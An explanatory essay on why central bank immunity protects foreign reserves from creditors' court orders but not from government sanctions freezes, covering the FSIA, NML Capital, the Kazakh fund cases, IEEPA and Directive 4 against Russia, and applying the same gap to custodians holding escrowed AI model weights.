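# Why central bank immunity does not stop government sanctions, and the same gap for escrowed AI model weights

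## How reserves held abroad can be lost, and what weight escrow is

When a central bank keeps money and securities in another country, the host state, central bank immunity stops creditors from using that state's courts to seize them. The domestic statutes that grant this immunity do not stop the host state's own government from freezing the assets, and lawyers disagree about whether international law does. The gap became famous on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom announced bans on transactions involving the Central Bank of Russia. Russia lost the use of a large part of its reserves without any creditor having won a case against it.

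The same gap would matter for AI model weights held in escrow. A country might want a custodian to hold a copy of a powerful model, so that it could count on access even if the developer or the developer's government later decided to withdraw it. That copy would also be in a host state's territory, where that state's courts and ministries could reach it. Reserves are the better place to start, because governments and creditors have fought over them for decades.

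### What a central bank owns abroad

Foreign reserves are assets in other countries' currencies. A central bank uses them to support its own currency and to pay for imports or foreign debts when money is short. Much of the world's foreign reserves is in dollars, according to *International Services & Seminars* from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the arm of the US central bank that deals with foreign central banks. Apart from banknotes, dollars are entries in a bank's books, and large dollar payments mostly settle through banks in the United States. A country that wants usable dollar reserves therefore holds a claim on someone abroad.

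Central banks have kept accounts with one another for more than a century. On 3 May 1917 the Federal Reserve signed its first reciprocal agreement with the Bank of England, under which each opened accounts on the other's books (Potter 2018, *The Federal Reserve and central bank cooperation over the past 100 years*). The motives included managing cross-border gold flows and making trade easier, according to slides from the New York Fed (2015). More than 200 account holders, most of them central banks or monetary authorities, now keep over 550 deposit and custody accounts at the New York Fed, according to its *Central Bank International Account Services*. According to the 2015 slides, central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank in Basel, held about half of all reserves kept as deposits. Central banks also had custody of about 60% of the reserves invested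 in government securities. Private institutions hold much of the remainder, including Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels.

With a cash deposit, the custodian owes the foreign central bank a sum of money rather than particular notes or coins. With securities in custody, the central bank does own the bonds, but a modern bond is an electronic record, and the owner can sell or pledge it only by telling the custodian to change the record. In both cases, the central bank needs the custodian to carry out its instructions to pay money or deliver bonds. If the law forbids the custodian to do so, the assets stay on the books at full value, but the central bank can't use them.

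The American measure against Russia worked this way. Ostrander (2023), the New York Fed's general counsel, explained in *Economic Sanctions and the Law of Central Bank Immunity* that the ban was formally less than a full block on Russia's assets. But it prohibited Americans and American institutions, including the New York Fed, from carrying out the Central Bank of Russia's instructions, which was enough to keep the money where it was.

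The host state can also help decide who may give the instructions. Under Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the US Secretary of State can certify to a Federal Reserve Bank which individuals control a foreign central bank's property. A representative of the foreign state whom the Secretary recognises, typically its ambassador, must first certify the same individuals to the Secretary. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, two people certified in this way, rather than the Taliban's appointees, instructed the New York Fed to move $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's money to a new fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people.

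### Three ways to lose the use of a deposit

A creditor can obtain a court order against the deposit. The host government can freeze the deposit with a blocking order, which forbids dealings in the property without official permission. It can also confiscate the property, which means taking ownership of it. News reports often call all of these "seizure", although they differ in almost every way that matters to the owner.

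| | Creditor's court order | Blocking order | Confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, at a creditor's request | The executive, under powers from the legislature | The executive or a court, under a specific legal power |
| Who receives the order | The custodian | The custodian and everyone else under the host state's jurisdiction | Usually the custodian |
| Does ownership change? | Only when the custodian hands the property over | No | Yes |
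| Can it be undone? | Until the handover, by the same court or on appeal | Yes, if the government lifts the order or grants a licence | Only if the state returns the property or pays compensation |

The creditor's route is the slowest. Someone with an unpaid claim against a foreign state sues, wins a judgment, and then looks for property to satisfy it. A court may first order an attachment, which bars the owner from moving the property, and then execution, which transfers it. International lawyers call attachment, arrest, execution and similar steps measures of constraint. Holders of defaulted Argentine bonds obtained an attachment of the Argentine central bank's reserves at the New York Fed, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 2011, holding that the account belonged to the central bank and was immune. Had the bondholders succeeded, the reserves would have been lost permanently, but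 Argentina's debt would have shrunk by the same amount, whereas a freeze does not reduce what a state owes.

A blocking order requires neither a debt nor a lawsuit. In the United States, the president declares a national emergency and issues the order, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually administers. The order immediately prohibits dealings of any kind in the blocked property. The owner keeps title but cannot exercise the powers that normally come with it without OFAC's permission. Everyone in the United States must comply, as must American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and American companies and their foreign branches. OFAC's definition of property includes intangible assets and future or contingent interests.

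In practice, the custodian does much of the enforcing. It must report blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. The New York Fed has released an internal compliance manual for the unit that handles foreign official accounts, which includes an appendix on loading new OFAC lists into the bank's filter. So the bank that holds a foreign central bank's reserves also checks that central bank's business against the host government's sanctions.

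The government that imposed a freeze can relax it by licence, which is official permission for a transaction that the order otherwise forbids. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, and a specific licence covers a named applicant. The $3.5 billion of Afghan money moved under a specific licence, out of assets that President Biden had blocked in February 2022. A freeze usually has no end date. Ostrander expected that Russia's assets could stay out of reach for a long time under the sanctions law of 2023. Calling a freeze "reversible" slightly understates the harm, because countries keep reserves for emergencies. A freeze that lasts through a war defeats much of that purpose, even if every dollar eventually comes back.

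Confiscation usually requires a separate and narrower legal power. The main American sanctions statute lets the president confiscate foreign property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. For that reason, Ostrander thought in September 2023 that the government probably could not take Russia's reserves without new legislation, which Congress passed in 2024. The government can also confiscate property through the courts. In May 2023 the United States transferred $5.4 million from an account traceable to the Russian businessman Konstantin Malofeyev for use in Ukraine, after he failed to contest charges of violating sanctions. Because that case involved a private person's money and a particular alleged offence, it is weak evidence of what a government may do to another state's central bank.

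### Immunity from suit and immunity from seizure

Two separate immunities protect a foreign state from its creditors. Jurisdictional immunity protects the state from being sued in the host state's courts. Immunity from execution protects its property from seizure through court proceedings, and can still apply after the state loses a lawsuit. A government may agree to let bondholders sue it in New York, lose the case, and still own reserves there that the bondholders cannot seize.

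The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* (2004), a treaty that has not entered into force, also distinguishes between a lawsuit against a state and measures of constraint against its property. Under Article 20, consent to the first does not imply consent to the second. Under Article 21, a central bank's property does not count as commercial, and commercial property is the main kind that a winning creditor can seize without the state's consent.

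Both immunities concern judicial acts. A court acts judicially when it applies the law to a dispute that somebody has brought before it. An executive act is an order that a president, minister or agency gives to carry out a policy, and it requires no plaintiff. Article 1 of the Convention limits the treaty to immunity from the jurisdiction of another state's courts, and Article 2 defines a court as any organ of a state, whatever its name, that is entitled to exercise judicial functions. On the ordinary meaning of those words, a finance ministry issuing a sanctions order is not a court. The provisions on property have the same limit, since they cover measures of constraint taken in connection with a proceeding before a court.

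The two kinds of act are not perfectly distinct. Courts can review a blocking order, but they usually decide whether the government stayed within its powers, not whether a foreign state's property can be used to pay its debts. Criminal forfeiture is a court proceeding that the government starts. The UN General Assembly addressed this case when it adopted the Convention, recording a general understanding that the treaty does not cover criminal proceedings.

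### Model weights and weight escrow

Chatham House defines model weights as the learned parameters of a trained model that determine its behaviour. They are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Meta released models for download under a licence that prohibited military use, but users allegedly used them that way anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, cites this example and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. The developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, which they can cut off. Their government can also order them to cut it off. On 2 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency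 and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to end that access (Andersson Lipcsey, 2026).

Weight escrow is meant to make such access harder to withdraw. A depositor, which could be the developer or its government, leaves a copy of the weights with a custodian. The custodian releases the copy to a beneficiary, the state or body that was promised access, if an agreed condition is met, such as the depositor ending remote access without a reason the agreement allows. Release might mean handing over the file, after which nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, or only letting the beneficiary run the model on the custodian's machines. The term "escrow" comes from commerce, where an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties. *Demonstrating Restraint*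 (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies it to AI differently, using it for money or chips that the United States would forfeit if it broke a promise. A central bank deposits its own money in a reserve account and can normally ask for it on any working day, whereas the beneficiary of a weight escrow has a conditional claim to something that somebody else made.

A state might ask for weight escrow before it joins an AI agreement because such agreements tend to trade restraint now for access later. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that countries could receive access to AI's benefits on condition that they cooperate on safety, and might then invest less in risky programmes of their own. They also recognise that a country might refuse, because international promises often lack robust enforcement and a country that has built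 its public services on a foreign model is exposed to a threat to revoke it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accordingly expects that some participants in a joint project would want the weights themselves. According to Lawfare, the White House science office has given partners no guarantee of uninterrupted access that is independent of export licensing. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to negotiate formal access commitments, but these are still promises. An escrowed copy would give the beneficiary more assurance than a promise, provided the custodian remained free to release it.

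Like the New York Fed when it holds a foreign central bank's account, the custodian of an escrowed model has instructions to follow but is also subject to the law of the place where it operates. A judge there could order it to surrender the copy to one of the depositor's creditors, and a ministry could forbid it to release the copy to anyone. A statute making the copy immune from attachment and execution would prevent the judge's order but not the ministry's ban. The beneficiary, like a central bank choosing where to keep its reserves, therefore needs to find out which branch of the host state's government any legal protection binds.

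## How immunity protects central bank deposits from creditors

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) limits when a creditor can seize a foreign central bank's money in New York. Before then, American law treated a foreign state's property as wholly immune from execution. The State Department had accepted since 1952 that people could sue foreign states over commercial dealings, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* in a later Argentine case recounts, but a creditor who won could not seize the state's property to collect. The FSIA let winning creditors seize some state property but kept central bank reserves immune.

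### The American statute, in the order a court applies it

Section 1609 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2021) makes a foreign state's property in the United States immune from attachment, arrest and execution, except as sections 1610 and 1611 provide. "Foreign state" includes the state's agencies, and American courts treat Argentina's central bank as an agency. A creditor therefore loses unless the property fits an exception.

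Section 1610, the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, lists the exceptions. If the property belongs to the state itself, a creditor with an American judgment must show that the state uses it for a commercial activity in the United States. The creditor must also meet one of seven grounds. The most useful for a bondholder is that the state has waived its immunity from execution, explicitly or by implication. Two others are that the state used the property in the same business that produced the claim, and that the judgment confirms an arbitral award. The rest cover narrower matters, such as expropriated property, liability insurance and terrorism. If the property belongs to a state agency that does business in the United States, the creditor need not show that the agency used that particular property commercially. In either case, a judge must find that a reasonable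 time has passed since the judgment before ordering attachment or execution.

Creditors have won under these exceptions. Investors holding defaulted Argentine bonds tried to attach the New York bank account of an Argentine agency that funds scientific research. The appeals court allowed it because the agency used the funds for a commercial activity in the United States, according to Justia's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2012). If the account had belonged to the central bank, the judges would have had to apply one more provision.

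That provision is section 1611(b)(1), which applies "notwithstanding the provisions of section 1610" and so overrides the exceptions there. It makes the property of a foreign central bank or monetary authority immune from attachment and execution if the bank holds it "for its own account". The immunity ends only if the bank or its government has explicitly waived it. An implied waiver, which can remove the protection of ordinary state assets, isn't enough.

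Central bank deposits are also better protected from attachment before judgment. A creditor who fears that the money will leave the country may want an attachment before the court has ruled on the debt. For ordinary commercial property, section 1610(d) lets a state explicitly waive its immunity from such an attachment. The waiver clause for central banks mentions only execution and attachment "in aid of execution", both of which follow a judgment. Ostrander, citing a 1993 decision by a New York trial court, concludes that nobody, including the bank itself, can waive a central bank's immunity from pre-judgment attachment.

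In 1976, a House of Representatives committee gave two reasons for the special rule. If creditors could seize central bank funds without an explicit waiver, foreign states might stop depositing money in the United States. Seizing another country's reserves could also cause serious diplomatic trouble. The first reason was partly self-interested, since foreign central banks lend a great deal to the American government. By 2009, foreign official accounts at the New York Fed held about 30% of the government's marketable debt.

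Argentina's central bank later did roughly what the committee had feared. In September 2001, according to the Second Circuit's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Banco Central de la República Argentina* (2011), it had $4.2 billion at the New York Fed and $10.2 billion at commercial banks in the United States. By December 2003 it had $500 million at the New York Fed and nothing at the commercial banks. It had spent billions of dollars defending the peso, and had moved most of its remaining dollars out of the United States to keep them from creditors. Some went to the Bank for International Settlements, which has treaty protection. The statute already made the New York money immune, but American courts had temporarily attached Argentine central bank funds in the 1990s before lifting the orders. An official of the bank said that attaching a large part of the reserves would have caused the peso to collapse.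 Immunity is much less useful to a country in a currency crisis if a court takes years to confirm it.

### NML Capital and the presumption of immunity

The investors in the 2011 case, NML Capital and EM Ltd, had refused Argentina's offers to exchange their defaulted bonds for new, generally less favourable ones. They held unpaid judgments worth nearly $2.4 billion. At the New York Fed they found the central bank's account, which held about $105 million on 30 December 2005.

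The investors argued that Argentina controlled its central bank so thoroughly that the two were one legal person, or "alter egos". There was evidence for this. The government had used the bank's reserves to repay $9.8 billion to the International Monetary Fund, and the president had removed the bank's governor for opposing another plan to pay government debt out of reserves. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that if the money was really Argentina's, the central bank could not be holding it for its own account.

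The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the decision because it considered the central bank's independence irrelevant. Section 1611(b)(1) protects "the property of a foreign state" when that property is a central bank's, so Congress evidently accepted that the same money might belong to both. History supported this reading, since in the mid-1970s governments controlled most central banks and many operated as departments of finance ministries. Protecting only independent central banks would have exposed a large share of the reserves in New York to creditors, which Congress wanted to avoid. The Department of Justice added that Congress had also protected "monetary authorities", a term that covers ministries doing a central bank's work. Ostrander's later summary of the rule makes an exception when a final court ruling has found that the bank and the government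 are alter egos, but the 2011 opinion contains no such exception.

The court still had to decide what "held for its own account" meant. The investors argued that a central bank holds money for its own account when it holds it for its own profit or advantage. The judges rejected this because nobody can separate a central bank's advantage from its country's. Argentina's central bank, for example, had to give part of its profits to the government. The New York Fed suggested looking at whose name was on the account, and Argentina's central bank suggested looking at whether a central bank used the money for traditional central banking.

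The court considered both the name on the account and the use of the money. If an account is in a central bank's name, the court presumes that the funds are immune. A creditor can rebut the presumption by "demonstrating with specificity" that the bank is not using the money for central banking functions as normally understood.

Showing that a central bank uses its deposits commercially does not help a creditor. Section 1610 exposes only state property in commercial use, and section 1609 keeps the rest immune. If commercial use also defeated the special rule for central banks, that rule would add almost no protection.

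The test was easy to apply to the Argentine account because the parties had agreed where the money came from. About $63 million related to changes in the dollar reserves that Argentine commercial banks had to keep with the central bank. The central bank had bought about $35 million more that day to manage the peso, and $1.2 million came from exporters under its exchange rules. The judges regarded all of these as standard central bank activities.

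Many central banks also act as their government's banker, so their accounts pay many kinds of government bills. *Central Bank Immunity, Sanctions, and Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Brunk, 2023) describes an American case about the Nigerian central bank's account at JPMorgan Chase, which paid for aircraft, military equipment, university tuition and consultants. The court held that paying a government's commercial debts was a standard central banking function. The Second Circuit acknowledged that there was no definitive list of such functions and that they would change over time. A central bank that ran a hotel and kept the proceeds in New York would probably lose the presumption of immunity for that money, but creditors will rarely find such favorable facts.

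The investors' last argument was that Argentina had waived the central bank's immunity. The bond terms irrevocably waived immunity for "the Republic or any of its revenues, assets or property". The court held that this clause did not cover the central bank, because a waiver must be clear and unambiguous and the clause mentioned neither the bank nor its reserves. By contrast, in bond litigation against Nicaragua, the same court had upheld a waiver that expressly included government agencies.

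The US government advised the Supreme Court not to hear an appeal, and the 2011 decision stood. In 2015 the Second Circuit again refused to let the bondholders collect from the central bank, and this time also rejected the claim that the bank was Argentina's alter ego (Caplin & Drysdale, *Second Circuit determines that Argentine central bank is not alter ego*, 2016).

### The same Kazakh fund in London and Stockholm

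The American test leaves open the difficult question of whether creditors can reach the sovereign wealth funds that some central banks manage. These are state-owned investment funds that often save oil revenue for later. The answer depends heavily on the country, as two cases about the National Fund of Kazakhstan show. The National Bank of Kazakhstan, the country's central bank, manages the fund for the government.

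In the English case, the investors won an arbitral award of almost $10 million after Kazakh authorities took over their housing project in Almaty. They tried to collect it from the fund's assets held by a custodian in London, about £3.1 million in cash and £91 million in securities. Under section 13 of the UK State Immunity Act 1978, a creditor can normally execute against state property in use for commercial purposes. The custodian's records showed some 120,500 trades in eighteen months, so the investors could argue that the assets were in commercial use.

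It failed because, under section 14(4), a central bank's property "shall not be regarded" as in commercial use. In *AIG Capital Partners Inc & Anor. v Kazakhstan*, the High Court judge, Aikens (2005), held that this covers any asset in which the central bank has some property interest, whatever its purpose in holding the asset, which lawyers call a categorical test. Aikens thought the rule sensible and easy to apply, because it spares courts an embarrassing inquiry into what a foreign central bank does with its money. The investors' lawyer objected that central banks could abuse such a wide immunity by trading commercially and then refusing to pay. He also noted a suspicion that Parliament had wanted to attract foreign reserves to the City of London.

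The claim to the cash also failed because the custodian owed that money to the National Bank, while the award was against the Republic of Kazakhstan. When a creditor tries to collect a debt from a bank, an English court can order the bank to pay only what it owes to the debtor.

Sixteen years later, other investors tried to collect from the same fund in Sweden. They held an award of about $500 million under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. Swedish enforcement officers had attached a cash account and shares in about thirty listed Swedish companies, worth more than $90 million in total according to *Swedish Supreme Court* (Mealey's, 2021). Sweden had no statute on state immunity in force, so its judges applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. They used the 2004 UN Convention as a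 guide to those rules.

In *Ascom v. Kazakhstan*, the Swedish Supreme Court (2021) adopted a functional test, under which the special protection for central banks covers only property with a clear connection to monetary policy. The attached shares belonged to the fund's savings portfolio, which the National Bank managed for high long-term returns. The court saw little difference between this portfolio and any other share portfolio, and remarked that a government body with no monetary role could have managed it just as well.

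Losing the special protection did not automatically expose the shares, because ordinary state property has some immunity too. The Swedish court asked whether Kazakhstan held them for a specific sovereign purpose, and decided that saving for future generations was too vague. Aikens, who had considered the same point in case his reading of section 14(4) was wrong, had reached the opposite conclusion. He held that the fund served sovereign purposes because managing a state's economy and revenue is a sovereign activity. The Swedish case went back to a lower court, which allowed enforcement to proceed, according to Mondaq's *Stati parties v Republic of Kazakhstan*.

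The dispute over the right test is partly about how to read Article 21 of the Convention. The article mentions how the state uses military property and cultural heritage, or what it intends to do with them, but it describes the central bank category only as "property of the central bank or other monetary authority". A Swedish appeals court had concluded from this difference that use was irrelevant and that the whole fund was immune. Brunk, who served as an expert in the case, thinks that inference is mistaken. In her view, the central bank category depends on who owns or controls the property, so the drafters did not need to mention use. The words "or other monetary authority" suggest that they cared about the institution's function. She also points to Article 2, under which a state agency with its own legal personality counts as part of the state only while it exercises sovereign authority.

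Brunk's reply explains why the drafters might have left out a test of use, but it doesn't show that they wanted judges to add one. The better argument for the functional test is that, if the protection exists because monetary policy is vital to a state, a government should not be able to shield an asset from creditors just by having the central bank manage it. The test does lead to more litigation. The Swedish court also seems to have made the party claiming immunity prove the link to monetary policy, whereas in New York the creditor must disprove it.

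If a central bank keeps only dollars and government bonds to support its currency, those reserves are immune from creditors under all three tests.

### A $500 million judgment and a $2 billion reserve

Suppose an investor has a final judgment for $500 million from a federal court in New York against a state that defaulted on its bonds. The state's central bank keeps $2 billion with a custodian in the same city. Of this, $1.7 billion is cash and US government bonds held to defend the currency, and $300 million is shares that the bank manages as a savings fund for the government. In the bond contract, the state waived immunity for itself and all its assets.

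While the lawsuit was pending, the investor could not attach any of the $2 billion, and the central bank was free to move it. If the money is still there after the judgment, the investor waits a reasonable time and asks for an order against the account. The judge starts from the rule in section 1609 that the account is immune. The investor invokes the exceptions in section 1610, relying on the waiver and arguing that trading securities is a commercial activity. If the judge accepted both points and the account belonged to the tourism ministry, the investor could now collect the whole $500 million.

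But the account is in the central bank's name, so the judge applies section 1611(b)(1) and presumes that all $2 billion is immune. The investor can't rebut the presumption for the $1.7 billion in reserves, because holding reserves is among the most typical things a central bank does. The investor's remaining argument is the waiver, but it does not mention the central bank, so the claim to that money fails, as a similar claim did in NML Capital.

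The outcome for the $300 million in shares is less certain. Brunk notes that the American cases adopting the central banking test did not involve sovereign wealth funds, so the investor would be asking for a new ruling. In London the shares would be immune along with everything else. In Stockholm the investor could probably take them, which would leave $200 million unpaid.

If the state had explicitly waived the central bank's immunity from execution in the bond contract, the investor could have taken $500 million and left the bank with $1.5 billion. Without that waiver, the investor still has a valid judgment and can look for other property while interest accumulates. Interest added almost $61 million to EM Ltd's judgment against Argentina between 2003 and January 2010.

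### The words that tie each text to courts

The wording of the immunity laws limits them to courts. Article 1 of the UN Convention restricts it to immunity from another state's courts, and Article 5 grants a state and its property immunity from those courts' jurisdiction. Articles 18 and 19 cover measures of constraint before and after a judgment, respectively, but only in connection with a court proceeding.

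The central bank clause in Article 21 doesn't mention courts, but it only takes central bank property out of the commercial exception in Article 19, so it is limited to court proceedings, as that article is. Section 14(4) of the UK Act similarly treats the property as non-commercial for the purposes of section 13, which protects state property from "any process for the enforcement of a judgment or arbitration award". Section 13 also bars injunctions against a state without its written consent, including the English "freezing injunction", a judge's order unrelated to sanctions.

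In October 2005, China passed a law that gives foreign central banks' property immunity from compulsory court measures, which it describes as property preservation and execution. Property preservation is the Chinese term for court orders that secure assets, often before judgment. The protection is reciprocal, so a country that gives China's central bank less immunity can expect less for its own central bank.

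| | What central bank property is immune from | Words that point to a court | Can anyone consent to measures before judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (1976) | Attachment and execution | "Attachment" and "execution", with exceptions for creditors who hold a court's judgment | No |
| UK State Immunity Act (1978) | Injunctions and enforcement of judgments or awards | "Process for the enforcement of a judgment or arbitration award" | Yes, in writing |
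| UN Convention (2004, not in force) | Measures of constraint before or after judgment | "In connection with a proceeding before a court of another State" | Yes, expressly |
| China's law (2005) | Property preservation and execution | "Judicial" compulsory measures | Yes, in writing |

The American text is the least explicit of the four, because section 1611(b)(1) doesn't contain the word "court". But Congress evidently regarded a freeze and an attachment as different things. The exceptions in section 1610 concern judgments and the creditors who hold them, and the later exception for victims of terrorism refers separately to property that the government has frozen under its sanctions powers. It is therefore hard to argue that "attachment" includes any official act that ties up property.

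A ministry's blocking order therefore falls outside the ordinary meaning of all four texts. The United Nations Convention doesn't authorise such orders either. Under its preamble, customary international law continues to govern whatever the Convention does not regulate, so anyone who argues that immunity also binds a finance ministry has to find that rule in customary law.

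## How a government freezes the same deposits

The United States freezes central bank deposits under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president control foreign-owned property during a declared national emergency. To freeze Russia's reserves, the president declared an emergency, the Treasury issued a ban under it, and the banks that held the money stopped carrying out Russia's instructions. No judge had to approve any of these steps.

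### From the emergency to the custodian's refusal

The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Biden declared one over harmful foreign activities of the Russian government on 15 April 2021, in Executive Order 14024, according to OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022). When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten months later, the Treasury could act under an order already in force, which helps explain how it issued a ban in four days.

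The ban is set out in a two-page document, OFAC's *Directive 4 (As Amended) Under Executive Order 14024*. In it, OFAC's director determined that Russia's central bank, National Wealth Fund and finance ministry are parts of the Russian government. The directive forbids any "United States person" to take part in "any transaction involving" the three bodies, including transferring assets to them or exchanging currency on their behalf. It also forbids evading the ban and attempting or conspiring to violate it.

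The ban on currency exchange matters because a central bank defends its currency by selling foreign reserves to buy it. OFAC (2026) said the directive was meant to keep Russia from using these bodies and their reserves to weaken other American sanctions.

Under Directive 4, an American bank breaks the law if it carries out the Russian central bank's instructions. The directive doesn't order Russia to do anything. Since May 2023, Americans who hold property in which Russia's central bank, National Wealth Fund or Ministry of Finance has an interest have also had to report it every year to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The report must include account numbers and the property's value on 31 May.

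A custodian that ignores the ban risks a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation is a crime, with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. In an opinion on frozen Iranian assets, the Justice Department concluded that Congress had protected anyone who complies in good faith with an IEEPA order. The Federal Reserve Bank would therefore owe creditors no damages even if a court later found that the president had exceeded his powers. So even a custodian that doubts an order's legality has good reason to obey it and let others challenge it.

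OFAC can license exceptions to the ban, and four general licences were in force in July 2026. One lets Americans and the companies they own pay the ordinary Russian taxes and import duties that their daily business there requires. Two cover civil nuclear energy, one of them specifically for the Paks II power plant in Hungary. The fourth allows certain transactions in which one of the three bodies only operates the clearing and settlement system, but no American bank may debit that body's account. None of the four gives Russia general use of its reserves.

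Other transactions need a specific licence, even when they have little to do with reserves. Russia charges foreign companies an "exit tax" when they sell their Russian businesses, and OFAC has information suggesting that these payments involve the three bodies. An American company that wants to leave must ask OFAC for permission to pay. Its application should give the size of the tax, the taxes it would keep paying in Russia if it stayed, and what would happen to its employees if it did not pay the exit tax.

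### The $2 billion account under a freeze

In the earlier example, a foreign state's central bank kept $2 billion in New York. An investor with a $500 million judgment could not seize the $1.7 billion of ordinary reserves and had an uncertain claim to the $300 million of shares in a savings fund.

Suppose the president now declares an emergency over that state's conduct, and OFAC issues a directive with the same wording as Directive 4. The central bank then tells the custodian to sell $200 million of bonds and use the proceeds to buy its own currency. The custodian refuses. It would also refuse to sell the shares, because the directive bans any transaction involving the central bank, whatever the bank uses the property for. The central bank therefore loses the use of all $2 billion within a day, and it doesn't matter whether a savings fund counts as central banking, the question on which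 judges in New York, London and Stockholm disagreed.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects a foreign state from lawsuits and its property from attachment, arrest and execution. An OFAC freeze involves no lawsuit. Brunk (2022), in *Does Foreign Sovereign Immunity Apply to Sanctions on Central Banks?*, argues that it also involves no attachment, arrest or execution, because those terms refer to steps that arise out of judicial proceedings, and OFAC acts without a court and without enforcing a judgment. On this reading, the Act's special rule for central banks does not apply, so it doesn't matter whether the state waived that protection.

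The central bank could sue to challenge the freeze, but immunity would not help it as a plaintiff, because immunity is a defence against other people's claims. It would have to argue that the president or OFAC had exceeded the powers Congress granted in IEEPA.

Immunity would matter if someone went to court to take the deposits. Brunk thinks, for example, that it would apply if the government tried to take central bank assets through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself.

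### How far the statute limits the president

The emergency requirement restrains presidents less than its wording suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. Three justices observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The government also argued in that case that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency at all.

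IEEPA also limits the president to property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", which includes a foreign central bank's account. A second requirement is that either the property or the person dealing with it must be subject to American jurisdiction. This is a more substantial limit, because it leaves bonds at a Belgian depository largely to the Belgian and European authorities.

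Directive 4 relies on the president's express power under IEEPA to "prohibit" transactions involving foreign property. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 raised the possibility that freezes were also open to challenge, but it concerned different words in the statute. The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The president had relied on "regulate" and "importation", and the majority found no power to tax in those words. The majority gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what IEEPA does allow, and cited a 1995 order against people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

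A challenger would need another argument, and Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* suggests one based on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates an extraordinary power. Opponents of sanctions can now invoke the doctrine because the justices who applied it refused to make an exception for foreign affairs. However, only three justices relied on it, and they also gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. Presidents have used it to freeze reserves, since Carter's 1979 order blocked the property of Iran's central bank by name. An ordinary freeze of reserves therefore looks safe after the ruling, but using IEEPA on reserves in some new way would be riskier.

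### Court attachments and the power to move money

Carter's order also led to the main decision on what happens when a blocking order and a court order cover the same property. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Carter blocked Iran's assets ten days later. The next day, OFAC issued a regulation that voided any attachment or judgment against those assets unless OFAC had licensed it. The government then licensed some lawsuits against Iran, including attachments before judgment, but reserved the right to revoke the licences at any time.

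Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, sued in December 1979, saying that Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it about $3.4 million for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. A federal court in California attached the property of several Iranian banks to secure the claim.

In January 1981 Iran released the hostages under an agreement with the United States. The US government promised to cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits and have American banks transfer the Iranian assets they held. A new international tribunal would decide the companies' claims, and $1 billion of the money would go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards. Carter revoked the licences, nullified the attachments and ordered the banks to send the assets to the New York Fed. Dames & Moore then sued the US government, arguing that once the president had frozen the assets,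 IEEPA allowed him only to continue the freeze or end it.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. IEEPA lets the president "nullify" and "compel" as well as "prohibit", and the justices refused to ignore the first two powers. Dames & Moore had also obtained its attachment under a licence it knew the government could revoke. Finally, Congress had meant the president to use frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" in dealing with a hostile country, and private creditors could have depleted those assets by attaching them one claim at a time.

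President Reagan had also suspended the companies' claims in American courts. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorise this, because a claim for money seeks to establish that somebody owes a debt and does not concern any particular foreign property. It still upheld the suspension, because Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle such claims by agreement with foreign governments.

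An American blocking order can thus defeat a court's attachment of the same deposit. This could have left custodians with conflicting orders, one from a judge to hold the money and one from the president to send it elsewhere. But the Justice Department wrote in its opinion that a judge would abuse the contempt power by punishing a custodian for disobeying an attachment order that the president had made unenforceable.

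IEEPA lets the president confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack. Under the 1981 decision in *Dames & Moore*, however, the president can order a bank to transfer frozen assets as well as hold them. The case is weak support for giving a country's reserves to somebody else against its will, because Iran had agreed to the terms, under which its assets would either return to it or pay its debts. In the tariff case, the Court also called the 1981 decision "exceedingly narrow". The 2024 law on confiscating Russian state assets would also have been unnecessary if IEEPA clearly allowed such confiscation.

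### Deciding who controls the account

The US government can also decide whose instructions the New York Fed should follow for a foreign central bank's deposits. Under Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the Secretary of State certifies who may control an account, which requires neither an emergency nor a finding of wrongdoing.

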